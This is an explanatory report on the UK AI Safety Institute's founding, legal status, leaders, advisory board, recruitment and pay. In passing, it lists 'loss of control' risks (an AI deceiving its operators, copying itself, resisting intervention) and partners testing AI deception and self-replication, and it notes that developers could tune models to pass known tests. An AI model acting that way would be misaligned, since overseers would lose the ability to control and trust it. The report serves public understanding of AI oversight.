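# The UK AI Safety Institute in 2023 and 2024: founding, leadership, staff and budget

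## What was the AI Safety Institute, and how was it created?

The AI Safety Institute (AISI, or the Institute) was a research body inside the British government that tested the most advanced artificial intelligence models and studied the risks they might pose. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, launched it on 2 November 2023, the last day of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It was the first state body of its kind. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a smaller government team that had existed for about half a year. The Institute still operates, but ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and it has a different parent body now that they have abolished DSIT, in July 2026.

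A model is the trained program underneath a product such as ChatGPT. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An evaluation is a systematic test of what an AI system can do and how well its safeguards hold, for instance whether a chatbot would give a novice useful help with a cyberattack. Pre-deployment testing means evaluating a model before its developer releases it. In 2023 and 2024 the Institute could do this only if the company agreed.

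### From taskforce to institute

Sunak and his Technology Secretary announced the original team in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce ("foundation model" is another term for a large general-purpose model). They based it on the unit that had handled Covid-19 vaccines. ChatGPT had come out the previous November, and few people in government could judge for themselves what such systems might do.

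A month later Sunak met chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at Downing Street. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes the meeting, citing two people with knowledge of it. After polite talk about economic opportunity, Sunak surprised his visitors by raising the dangers of AI and asking why they had signed a declaration that ranked it with pandemics and nuclear war. He invited them to a summit in November and got each of them to agree to let the Taskforce test their company's newest models before release, a commitment no other country had yet secured.

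Sunak announced the deal in a speech in June, saying the companies would give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. Officials had negotiated the wording with the companies but left the technical details of access open, and TIME describes relations growing strained over the following weeks. The government asked for the models' weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that in effect are the model. Having the weights would allow far deeper study than typing questions into a model. The companies would not consider handing them over, because the weights were their most valuable property, they had spent millions of dollars guarding them against theft, and if one government received them, others would ask, including undemocratic ones. Officials soon found that they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, so they dropped the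 request and privately conceded that making it had been a mistake.

Another worry was that company staff might watch the tests, since a developer who knew the questions could adjust a model to pass them. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the government's tests and not to require individual testers to identify themselves, while the testers agreed to type nothing classified into the models. The testers used stand-ins instead, such as questions about a harmless virus, reasoning that a model able to give detailed laboratory advice about one virus could give it about another.

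Ian Hogarth became chair of the Taskforce in June, and in September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce when it published its first progress report (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*). On 26 October Sunak announced that Britain would establish an AI Safety Institute. *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter of 2 November from the Technology Secretary to a House of Lords committee, described the Taskforce's move into "a more permanent structure". In a session that UK Parliament transcribed, the chair of a Lords committee later remarked to ministers on the team's "continual name changes".

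On the second afternoon of the summit, political leaders and the companies developing frontier AI agreed to collaborate on safety testing, and the British government presented the Institute as its contribution. The government's press release that day, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, carried endorsements from the American, Canadian, Japanese and Singaporean governments and from seven technology companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. Germany was cooler, stating that its government was "interestedly taking notice". The Institute already had partnerships with the new US AI Safety Institute and with Singapore. Its most urgent task was to have tests ready for the powerful models that companies expected to release in 2024.

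### The founding paper

DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) describes the design of the new body. It is a command paper (CP 960), a document that ministers present to Parliament. A command paper can set out policy but does not make law.

DSIT gave the Institute the mission to "minimise surprise", so that sudden leaps in AI would not catch Britain or the rest of the world unprepared. The phrase is unusual for a safety body, and the aim is modest. It requires the Institute to find out what is coming and tell the people who need to know, but leaves stopping it to others. The three functions in the paper fit this reading.

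Evaluation came first, with four early priorities:

- **Dual-use capabilities:** whether a system could help people commit cybercrime, obtain weapons, misuse biology or chemistry, or run large disinformation campaigns.
- **Societal impacts:** biased outputs, manipulation, psychological and privacy harms, and effects on democracy.
- **System safety and security:** how well safeguards stand up to deliberate attack.
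- **Loss of control:** whether a system can deceive its operators, copy itself without help or adapt to human attempts to intervene.

The second function was research, chiefly on questions that companies and universities were neglecting, such as evaluators' tendency to underestimate what a system can do. The third was exchanging information. Competition law and trade secrets limit what AI companies can tell one another, and DSIT thought the Institute could be a trusted intermediary between them, as well as between companies, governments, academics and the public. All sharing would be voluntary. The Institute would also provide the secretariat for an international report on the science of AI safety, led by the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

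The Institute was not a regulator and would not determine government regulation. It would not declare any system "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions. Under DSIT's definition, an evaluation was not a pass/fail test. Part of the reason was scientific. Evaluations might miss the upper limits of what a system could do or fail to show that its safeguards worked, so they could not support a safety certificate. In November 2024, the Institute's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, wrote in their review *Our First Year* that its tests were not "government safety certificates". Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, told TIME that the science was too weak to rule out all risks with confidence. He added that some of the experiments that might have given more confidence could be done only inside the companies, given the access the Institute had at the time.

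The Institute took over the Taskforce's safety research and evaluations, along with its researchers, chair and external advisory board. The Taskforce's work on finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities stayed in DSIT as policy work. The Taskforce had both promoted AI and studied its dangers, and this split left the Institute with little of the promotional work. Some economic motive remained, since DSIT also argued that safer AI would lead to wider adoption in Britain.

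### A directorate inside a ministry

The Institute was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). A directorate is a division of a ministry, headed by a civil servant called a director. It has no legal identity of its own, so the Institute's actions were legally those of the department.

This allowed the government to move quickly. Sunak announced the Institute on a Thursday and opened it the following Thursday, with a research team already at work. A statutory body, whose existence and powers are set out in an Act of Parliament, would have had to wait for a bill. But the "permanent footing" that the press release claimed for the Taskforce was only an intention, because no law stopped a later minister from renaming the Institute, narrowing its work or moving it elsewhere. The Institute also had no power to compel a company to hand over a model, answer a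 question or delay a release. DSIT acknowledged in the founding paper that research and evaluations would "depend on access to frontier AI systems", and said the government would "seek" to have the promises made to the Taskforce extended to the Institute.

One argument for putting testers inside government was that, in 2023, most evaluations of the strongest models took place within the companies that built them, to no common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Universities or private auditors might have filled some of that gap, but not easily all of it, because tests that bear on national security require very sensitive knowledge. Donelan added that running such tests could have legal ramifications for private actors. Ministers also needed to understand the technology better before they could regulate it well. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, made the more political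 argument to TIME that a body representing the public should make pivotal decisions about AI, and that only governments can legitimately provide one.

Critics could answer that a public body that relies on companies' goodwill is poorly placed to hold them to account. The dispute over model weights supports this view. TIME reported that officials came away believing it was far more important to keep the companies friendly than to risk losing access. The Institute often did not publish its results or say whether a company had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property, so outsiders had little way to check whether the relationship was too close. Access was also uncertain. In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee raised concerns about press reports that the Institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite what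 the companies had agreed at Bletchley, according to Computer Weekly. Publicity was about the only sanction available. The committee wanted the next government to publicly name any developer that did not submit its models, according to the press notice carried by Wired-Gov.

The Institute's staff did not really dispute their dependence on the companies. Irving told TIME that they wanted to preserve those relationships, and that this was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". But he said the Institute would ask for weights again, "more intensely", if its work needed them. Hogarth defended the arrangement by saying that no country or company could deal with AI safety alone, and people inside the Institute argued that a government without technical expertise would have no say.

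They could also point out that by January 2025 the Institute had tested at least three frontier models before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Narayan (2026), the minister responsible for AI, told Parliament in a written answer that over 30 models had been tested in total and that the findings had led to changes before release. He did not name the models or the changes, so the claim is hard for outsiders to assess. If accurate, it shows that voluntary access worked with companies that chose to cooperate, but it is little evidence of what would happen if one refused.

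### The promised statute, the new name and the new parent

A change of government seemed likely to settle the matter. Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the party made a similar commitment in that month's King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative programme. In November, Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to put the Institute on a statutory footing. They expected this to make it clearer to developers how to work with the Institute, and to give the Institute "the power and independence" it needed. As a directorate, the Institute had neither protection from ministers nor power over companies, and an Act could provide one without the other.

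Peter Kyle, Labour's Technology Secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the Institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a Commons committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained that the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other parts of DSIT would handle, and it would gain a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office. The founding paper had included biased outputs among the Institute's evaluation priorities fifteen months earlier, but Kyle could drop that priority by announcement because no Act defined the Institute's purpose.

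The commitment to legislate, meanwhile, weakened. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer of 31 March, DSIT minister Clark (2025) still expressed a clear "ambition" to bring forward legislation on the most powerful systems, with a public consultation "in due course". In July an MP asked whether the Institute would receive statutory powers. Clark's reply, *AI Security Institute* (2025), did not mention the Institute, but gave the government's view that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use.

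In July 2026 a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT. On 21 July his government announced an Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, led by the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo (Markson, 2026, *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*). The next day, the UK government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* assigned the Institute to the Cabinet Office, whose core functions were to become part of the new Office. On 24 July, the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* described the Institute as moving to the new Office itself. Some official pages still place the Institute in DSIT, including the footer of the web page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), dated 30 November.

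The same reorganisation created an "AI Taskforce", which is easily confused with the 2023 taskforce. Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, chairs it, and it works on government strategy and the adoption of AI. The Institute is now closer to the Prime Minister than it was in DSIT, but the move, like its change of name, was a ministerial decision. In the House of Lords, the crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko asked for reassurance that the Institute would keep its momentum. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* quotes him predicting that such a reorganisation would take 12 months, which "is an eternity in AI".

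Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing published in October, found that the government had still not introduced the legislation it promised in 2024. Ministers had gained a power under the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make regulations on AI safety, aimed particularly at illegal AI-generated content, but had not used it. Narayan (2026), writing to the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in September, said only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". By 12 October he was promising to "legislate wherever necessary", in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). He was referring to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which concerns the protection of essential services.

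In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the Institute's work as "invaluable" but listed its lack of statutory powers for model access among ten critical gaps in Britain's arrangements. The committee warned that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access to models before release, or action when the Institute and a company disagreed about safety. It also noted that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, a difficulty that a British statute could not fully remove. On 30 November, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the Institute's help with independent evaluation. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI and promised to pass the cyber security bill, but he did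 not promise a bill for the Institute.

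## Who led the Institute, and how was authority divided?

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired the Institute, and Oliver Ilott, a civil servant from the Prime Minister's private office, was its director. Jade Leung, who came from OpenAI, became chief technology officer, and Geoffrey Irving, Chris Summerfield and Yarin Gal were research directors. Because the Institute was a directorate of DSIT, the department's most senior official and its ministers had the final say over the Institute's money and answered to Parliament for its work.

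### The chair and his line to the Prime Minister

Hogarth took up his post in June 2023, when the Institute was still the Foundation Model Taskforce. He had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and since 2018 he had co-written the *State of AI* report, an annual survey of progress in the field. The government expected his commercial experience and industry connections to be useful, according to its press release *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The job was unpaid, and he did it while working at Plural.

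Hogarth reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. In September 2023 he told a House of Lords committee that his instructions were to build a research team quickly so that it could help the government decide what guardrails AI needed (Communications and Digital Committee, *Large language models*, transcript, 2023). He helped hire the first researchers and wrote the team's public progress reports.

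It is less clear how much Hogarth could decide alone. The government promised him and his team the same "delegated authority" as the Covid-era Vaccine Taskforce, so that they could make decisions quickly. But in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), Hogarth acknowledged that his team "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". DSIT's permanent secretary, the civil servant who runs the department, was the accounting officer and so answered personally to Parliament for the Taskforce's spending. The Treasury applied its usual spending controls, and DSIT's ministers were accountable to Parliament. Hogarth's influence therefore seems to have rested mostly on his access to Sunak and on ministers' willingness to back him.

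The same hierarchy applied after the launch. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) records that on 8 November 2023, when the committee asked about the new Institute, Emran Mian, a DSIT director general (the rank above director), explained its purpose, hiring and funding. The following May, the minister Viscount Camrose stated in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that the Institute reported directly to the Technology Secretary, who would update Parliament. Camrose did not mention the Prime Minister, but the question was about how findings would reach Parliament, so his answer does not show that Hogarth had lost his line to Downing Street.

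### A director, but no chief executive

Hogarth announced Ilott's arrival as director on 7 September 2023, eight weeks before the Institute launched. Ilott had been deputy principal private secretary at 10 Downing Street, where he led the office that handled domestic policy for the Prime Minister. Earlier, he had managed civil servants working on the Brexit negotiations and legislation and then, during 2020, the Cabinet Office staff who planned Covid-19 strategy. Before joining the civil service, he was a researcher at the Institute for Government, a think tank, according to his official biography, DSIT's *Ollie Ilott*.

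He had no background in AI research. Hogarth wanted someone who could recruit and lead a strong civil service team and who knew how decisions were made at the centre of government. He praised the new hire's "General Groves" energy, a reference to the army engineer who managed the Manhattan Project while physicists led the science. The intended division of labour at the Institute was fairly similar.

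DSIT said in the Institute's founding paper that a process for appointing a chief executive would "launch shortly". There is no sign that anyone took the post. The Institute's progress reports of February and May 2024 introduced its senior researchers but no chief executive, and Ilott was still signing its publications as director that November. It is unclear whether DSIT held a competition. Most likely, ministers dropped the idea and left Ilott in charge.

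In British government, a chief executive usually runs a body with its own management, such as an executive agency, rather than a directorate. Appointing one could therefore have been a step towards separating the Institute from DSIT, although the founding paper did not set out the post's powers.

### The technical leaders

Leung joined in October 2023. She had a doctorate in AI governance from Oxford, according to UKTN's *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to the prime minister* (2025), and had led OpenAI's governance team. Perrigo wrote in a TIME profile that she left OpenAI that month to become the Institute's chief technology officer, but she seems to have received that title later. Hogarth praised her work in his February 2024 progress report without giving her a title, and the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) announced her appointment as chief technology officer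 in May.

Her main task was to turn a new team into one that could do advanced safety research. She recruited staff and oversaw the design of the Institute's evaluations. The tests for loss of control were more speculative than the others. Her training was in governance, which suited the Institute because ministers as well as engineers had to understand its results.

Gal was the first research director. He ran the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning Group and kept his post as associate professor at Oxford when he joined the Taskforce in September 2023. Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, was appointed next. His college, Wadham, announced the appointment on 23 January 2024 in *Christopher Summerfield is appointed Research Director at the UK AI Safety Institute* (2024), and the Institute announced it on 5 February. He had worked with DeepMind since it was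 a small start-up, and the Institute put him in charge of research on societal impacts, including how using AI systems affects people.

The February announcement also named Irving. In *AI Safety Institute*, his third progress report, Hogarth (2024) presented Irving as proof of how far the team had come. When Hogarth was first hiring, one candidate had told him he might get some good people but probably never "someone like Geoffrey Irving". Irving had led Google DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team, which worked on making advanced AI systems safe. Before that he had led a safety team at OpenAI and co-led a Google Brain group that trained neural networks to prove theorems. He was best known for "debate", a proposed way to supervise systems more capable than people, in which two AIs argue against each other and a human judges. LawZero's biography, *Geoffrey Irving*, lists earlier work on computational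 physics and geometry at Pixar and Weta Digital, and screen credits on *Ratatouille* and *WALL•E*.

Irving accepted the job in December 2023 but did not start until April 2024, he writes in *Reflections on AISI* (Irving, 2026). At first he spent about four-fifths of his time on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. He spent the rest advising on everything from statistics to the likely pace of AI progress. Within days of starting, he was also doing diplomatic work, checking the technical wording of the commitments that companies would make at the AI summit in Seoul that May.

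The Institute later changed Irving's title to chief scientist, apparently without an announcement. The change probably came before the end of 2024, because the Institute already used the new title to introduce him in *Why I joined AISI*, an essay he wrote in the year he started. By his account, he gradually moved from his own research programme to advising most of the Institute's teams, which suggests that his role widened rather than that he took a new job.

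None of the early documents set out exactly how authority was divided between Ilott and the researchers. Ilott and Leung signed the Institute's first-year review together in November 2024, which suggests a partnership between the civil service and technical sides. DSIT formalised something similar in June 2026, when it advertised for a director and a chief research officer to be "equal co-leaders" of about 200 staff. According to the AI Security Institute's advert *Director AISI*, the director would lead on policy, national security and operations, and the chief research officer on scientific direction and technical capability. The Institute's companion advert, *Chief Research Officer*, made the researcher "personally accountable" for its scientific impact and offered at least £230,000 a year, against a maximum of £162,500 for the director.

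### Two early departures

Two researchers whom Hogarth had presented as important recruits in 2023 had left by February 2024. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge who worked on deep learning and AI alignment, had helped the Taskforce plan its research before the Bletchley summit. Hogarth wrote that Krueger, after six months, was returning to academia and to AI safety advocacy. His departure was not very surprising, since Hogarth had described his role from the start as work in the run-up to the summit.

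Rumman Chowdhury's departure is harder to explain. Computer Weekly reported when she joined that she came from Humane Intelligence and had previously led Twitter's team on machine learning ethics, transparency and accountability. Hogarth announced her as a research director in October 2023. Three months later he wrote that they had agreed to find "other ways of collaborating", in part so that she could focus on her other projects, but he gave no other reason. He put both departures in the context of strengthening the team around "a core research and engineering roadmap", which may mean that the Institute had narrowed its plans. It had not abandoned work on social harms, however, because his report assigned that subject to Summerfield.

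### The External Advisory Board

The Taskforce announced a board of outside advisers in September 2023, and the Institute inherited it. The board had seven initial members:

| Member | Position in September 2023 |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor at the Université de Montréal and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour |
| Paul Christiano | Co-founder of the Alignment Research Center, formerly head of OpenAI's language model alignment team |
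| Matt Collins | Deputy National Security Adviser for intelligence, defence and security |
| Anne Keast-Butler | Director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency |
| Alex van Someren | Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security, formerly a venture capitalist |
| Helen Stokes-Lampard | General practitioner and chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges |
| Matt Clifford (vice-chair) | Joint representative of the Prime Minister for the AI summit, and chair of ARIA, a government research funding agency |

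The board's job was to advise, and DSIT gave it no stated power over the Institute's budget, research or publications. Its main value was probably in bringing together AI researchers, who knew how the models worked, and intelligence officials, who knew how an attacker might use them. Hogarth told the Lords that companies had been trying to work out the security implications of their technology without the state's expertise. Mian credited the board with introducing the government to Bengio, who later chaired the international report on AI safety.

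At the same Lords hearing, Baroness Harding objected that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. She pointed out that Mary Warnock, whose inquiry had shaped British law on embryo research, was a philosopher rather than a biologist. She also doubted that a team of AI researchers could design good guardrails by itself. Hogarth asked for patience, since he was only 11 weeks into the job, and said more members would follow. He argued that Stokes-Lampard represented the experience of ordinary patients, some of whom were using ChatGPT to diagnose themselves before coming to the surgery. He put security first because he thought security risks seemed urgent and a new organisation that tried to do everything would achieve nothing.

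His point about priorities was reasonable for a team preparing for a summit seven weeks away. It was a weaker answer about the board's membership, because a doctor's experience with patients is not a substitute for training in ethics or independence from the state and the industry. In May 2024 the Institute still described the board as made up of national security, technical "and other specialists", and the three members it named were Bengio, Keast-Butler and Collins.

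At the hearing, Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, supported the Taskforce but warned that a central group of experts can absorb technical knowledge quickly but often struggles to spread it through the rest of an organisation. He also wondered why the security work was not in the Ministry of Defence. Having senior security officials on the board partly addressed this concern, but it did not give other departments their own technical staff.

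### Hogarth's investments

Hogarth had invested in some of the companies whose technology he was to scrutinise, most notably Anthropic. When he took the job, he and Sarah Munby, then DSIT's permanent secretary, reviewed all his investments and agreed which ones conflicted with the role. DSIT's official register, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2024), sets out the terms they agreed.

Munby and Hogarth identified four of Hogarth's holdings as directly within the Taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. Hogarth sold the first three, along with his stake in Faculty, which they had judged to be outside the scope. The sale price was fixed at the shares' value in June 2023, when he became chair, so he could not profit from any later rise in their value. He kept his Stability AI shares but arranged to receive no personal gain from them.

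Under the agreement, he would also take no part in procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and he would not share non-public information from his government role with outside interests. He could continue his normal work at Plural, but he had to stay out of its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the Institute's scope.

Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords committee, told Hogarth that people had raised questions about his conflicts of interest. She thought such conflicts were inevitable for someone from industry and could be managed, but she urged that DSIT publish the details to protect him and the public. Hogarth welcomed the scrutiny. He said there was "some definite lunacy" in taking an unpaid job and then giving up valuable shares, and that publication should wait until the sales were complete. DSIT first published the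 register on 18 October 2024, 13 months after the hearing and 16 months after his appointment.

The fixed price was a strong safeguard because it removed any reward for helping a company while a sale was pending. Other parts of the agreement relied more on trust. Hogarth, an active technology investor, was learning confidential information about AI companies, and outsiders could not easily check that he kept it to himself. The register gives no dates, buyers or values for the sales, so it does not show whether he still held Anthropic shares while officials were negotiating access to the company's models in 2023.

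### Changes since 2024

Ilott left the directorship in August 2025, when DSIT promoted him to interim director general for AI, but he remained responsible for the Institute. DSIT advertised the permanent post in February 2026 (Dunton, 2026, *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*). By June, DSIT's job adverts listed Ilott as director general for emerging technology and AI, without the "interim".

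Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, replaced him as interim director that autumn. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* saw the appointment as confirming the Institute's focus on national security, which ministers had already signalled by renaming it. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026, and Henry de Zoete became director, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*. De Zoete had been Sunak's AI adviser and had helped set up the Institute. Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer. He had been head of safety in the original Taskforce and later deputy director of the Institute's research unit, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*. On 30 November the Institute called de Zoete and Burnikell its "Directors".

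Leung had also become the Prime Minister's AI adviser in August 2025 and divided her time between Downing Street and the Institute. She gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons at the end of September 2026 and became the Institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She also advises the government's new AI Taskforce on security.

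Irving announced in 2026 that he was leaving for family reasons to return to the San Francisco Bay Area, and that he planned to start an alignment research non-profit there. He said he would remain an adviser to the Institute. In late November the AI Security Institute no longer listed him among its leaders, though some biographies still call him its chief scientist. It did not list Gal or a chief research officer either. Its research directors were Summerfield and Pawan Mudigonda, a former Google DeepMind scientist. Hogarth was still chair.

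## How did it recruit researchers, and why did it plan a San Francisco office?

The Institute attracted AI researchers mainly by offering public-interest work alongside well-known colleagues. It paid them much more than most civil servants earned but far less than the top AI companies could offer. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers, and it hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The government announced a San Francisco office to recruit from the Bay Area and work more closely with American companies and officials. It is unclear whether the office ever opened.

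### The size of the technical team

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher. This was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD in April to advise Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary. By September, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce, the team included people who had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and several AI safety organisations. Hogarth's four progress reports give these figures:

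| Date | Technical researchers | Combined frontier AI experience | Partner organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 years | None announced |
| 7 September 2023 | No figure | More than 50 years | 4 |
| 30 October 2023 | No figure | 150 years | 11 |
| 5 February 2024 | 23 | 168 years (January) | More than 20 |
| 20 May 2024 | More than 30 | No figure | No figure |

Hogarth announced the target of 50 to 60 researchers in February 2024. Over the next three and a half months the team grew by about two researchers a month. At that rate it would have had about 45 by the end of December, so it needed to hire faster to reach even 50. It is unknown whether the Institute met its target, because Ilott and Leung gave no headcount in their November 2024 review and no figure for the end of the year has been found.

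These figures leave out policy and operations staff, and the Institute's total headcount in this period is harder to establish. In *Artificial Intelligence: Risk Assessment*, a written answer of February 2024, the DSIT minister Saqib Bhatti said the department's AI Policy Directorate and the Institute had "roughly 200 officials" between them, but did not say how many worked for each. In May, Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that the Institute had "just over 30 London staff", which was probably the technical team alone.

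### Counting years of experience

Hogarth preferred to measure progress by the research team's combined years of experience in frontier AI. In September 2023 he suggested this as a metric of the state's capacity in the field, and by February 2024 he was calling it the Institute's "core KPI" (key performance indicator).

The measure does show that the team was fairly senior. If the 168 years recorded in January belonged to the 23 researchers whom Hogarth counted in early February, they averaged a little over seven years each, compared with Rajkumar's three. This was useful to know because a government could easily have filled the same posts with recent graduates.

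Total years of experience is a poor guide to what the team could do, however. Ten researchers with five years' experience each count the same as five researchers with ten, although ten people can run more tests. The total also rises without any hiring, since a team of 20 gains about five years of experience every three months. That could account for more than a quarter of the increase from 150 to 168 years between November and January. Hogarth did not explain what counted as frontier AI experience, or whether a part-time professor counted as much as a full-time engineer. The total also doesn't show whether the team had the right mix of skills, such as biology and cybersecurity.

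In October 2023 Hogarth described the increase from 50 to 150 years of combined experience as tripling the research team's "capacity", which was a generous interpretation. In May 2024 he reported the number of researchers instead of their combined experience.

### How hiring worked

In the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report, Hogarth wrote that the hardest part of building the team was persuading leading AI researchers to join the government. Salaries in the field had "ballooned", and AI companies offered prestige and the chance to learn from the best people. He wrote that the Taskforce couldn't compete on pay but could "compete on mission".

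This worked for Geoffrey Irving, for example. He wrote that he had moved from Google DeepMind partly because safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI, and governments needed to understand the risks in time to act. He also thought he could have more impact at the Institute, because few senior researchers were doing technical work close to policy. He asked many people for advice, and all but one thought the Institute was the better choice.

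Well-known recruits then helped to attract others. When Hogarth announced that Irving and Chris Summerfield were joining, he listed them with Jade Leung and Yarin Gal and invited researchers who would love to work with such people to apply. In a June advert for researchers, the AI Safety Institute (2024) likewise mentioned senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and professors from leading universities.

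The team still had important gaps at the start of 2024. In January, the AI Safety Institute advertised for people to "build and lead" teams on cyber misuse, loss of control and the strength of models' safeguards. It also wanted a head of engineering, a chief information security officer, research scientists and engineers.

Candidates for software jobs could face a coding test, a take-home technical task and four interviews. The Institute offered fixed-term contracts and secondments, in which an employer lends an employee to another organisation. In an early advert, *Senior Research Engineer (AI Safety Institute)*, DSIT asked for at least four days a week for six months. By June 2024 the minimum for researchers was 12 months. Staff had to spend part of the week in Whitehall but could do some work remotely.

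University researchers could join on more flexible terms. Gal kept his Oxford post, and Summerfield still leads a laboratory there. This let the Institute hire professors who would not have given up their chairs for a temporary government job, but it had to share their time with their universities.

Other specialists joined on secondment. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang came to the Taskforce from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit they founded to work on public involvement in technology, and helped design tests of AI's effects on society. In the Institute's founding paper, DSIT thanked companies and civil society groups that had offered to lend staff, without naming them. A partnership with Canada in May 2024 included plans for exchanges between the two countries' institutes.

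Secondment could also help DSIT recruit people who did not meet nationality rules. In one 2024 recruitment campaign for software engineers, DSIT could not sponsor visas, and the jobs were open mainly to British, Irish and some Commonwealth and European applicants. DSIT encouraged others to apply anyway, because it might be able to take them on secondment from their employer or a third party.

The Institute relied on partner organisations for expertise that its own team lacked:

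- **ARC Evals**, a non-profit, had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test whether their models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. It helped the Taskforce assess risks from models slightly more advanced than those then available.
- **Trail of Bits**, a cybersecurity firm, studied how frontier AI might affect attacks on computer systems. Heidy Khlaaf, who had led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's Codex model, was in charge of this work.
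- **Apollo Research** helped the team study deception by AI models and loss of human control.
- **OpenMined** worked on technical infrastructure for safety research across governments and research organisations.

Other partners included the research institute RAND and the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. On 9 February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) reported a total of 22 partner organisations, almost one for every technical researcher, so the size of the in-house team probably understates how many people contributed to its tests. But the progress reports do not include how many staff each partner provided or how much work it did.

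### Pay

DSIT's *Senior Software Engineer (AI Safety Institute)* (2024), an advert published in June, offered £65,000 to £135,000 depending on seniority. This consisted of a base salary of £35,720 to £68,770 and an allowance of £29,280 to £66,230, which nearly doubled an engineer's pay. DSIT's *UX Engineer*, an advert from the same summer for someone to design the interfaces of testing software, offered £85,000 to £115,000, about half of it as an allowance.

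Other government technology jobs on the same recruitment site usually paid much less. HM Land Registry, for example, offered a senior software developer £46,058 to £50,715. The Cabinet Office's own AI unit came closer, offering a lead engineer £67,126 to £103,924. No 2023 advert stating a salary has been found, so it is unclear whether the Taskforce's first recruits had similar terms.

AI companies could pay several times as much as the Institute. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), staff below the senior leadership could earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000) by May 2026, and many had turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there. A package worth $2 million a year would be about ten times that maximum. Companies probably reserve such offers for the researchers they most want, and the Institute had the most trouble recruiting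 those same researchers. The gap would probably be smaller for an ordinary software engineer.

### Hiring from the companies under test

Former employees of AI companies knew how those companies built and tested their most advanced models, expertise the government could hardly have found elsewhere. But the Institute was supposed to provide evaluations "independent of commercial pressures", as DSIT put it in the founding paper, and it was now relying on people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to examine those companies' products.

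A researcher might have friends at a former employer, or might have absorbed its view of which risks matter. Another concern is that researchers might go back. DSIT hired software engineers for 18 to 24 months, and AI companies were an obvious place to look for their next job. Some staff described their time at the Institute to the New York Times as a government "tour of duty", which suggests they did not expect to stay long.

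The Taskforce said the usual civil service rules would apply. In September 2023 Hogarth promised that every appointment would comply with DSIT's policy on conflicts of interest. People who left would come under the business appointment rules, which can restrict the jobs officials take after leaving government. He did not explain whether researchers could keep shares in a former employer or help to test its models.

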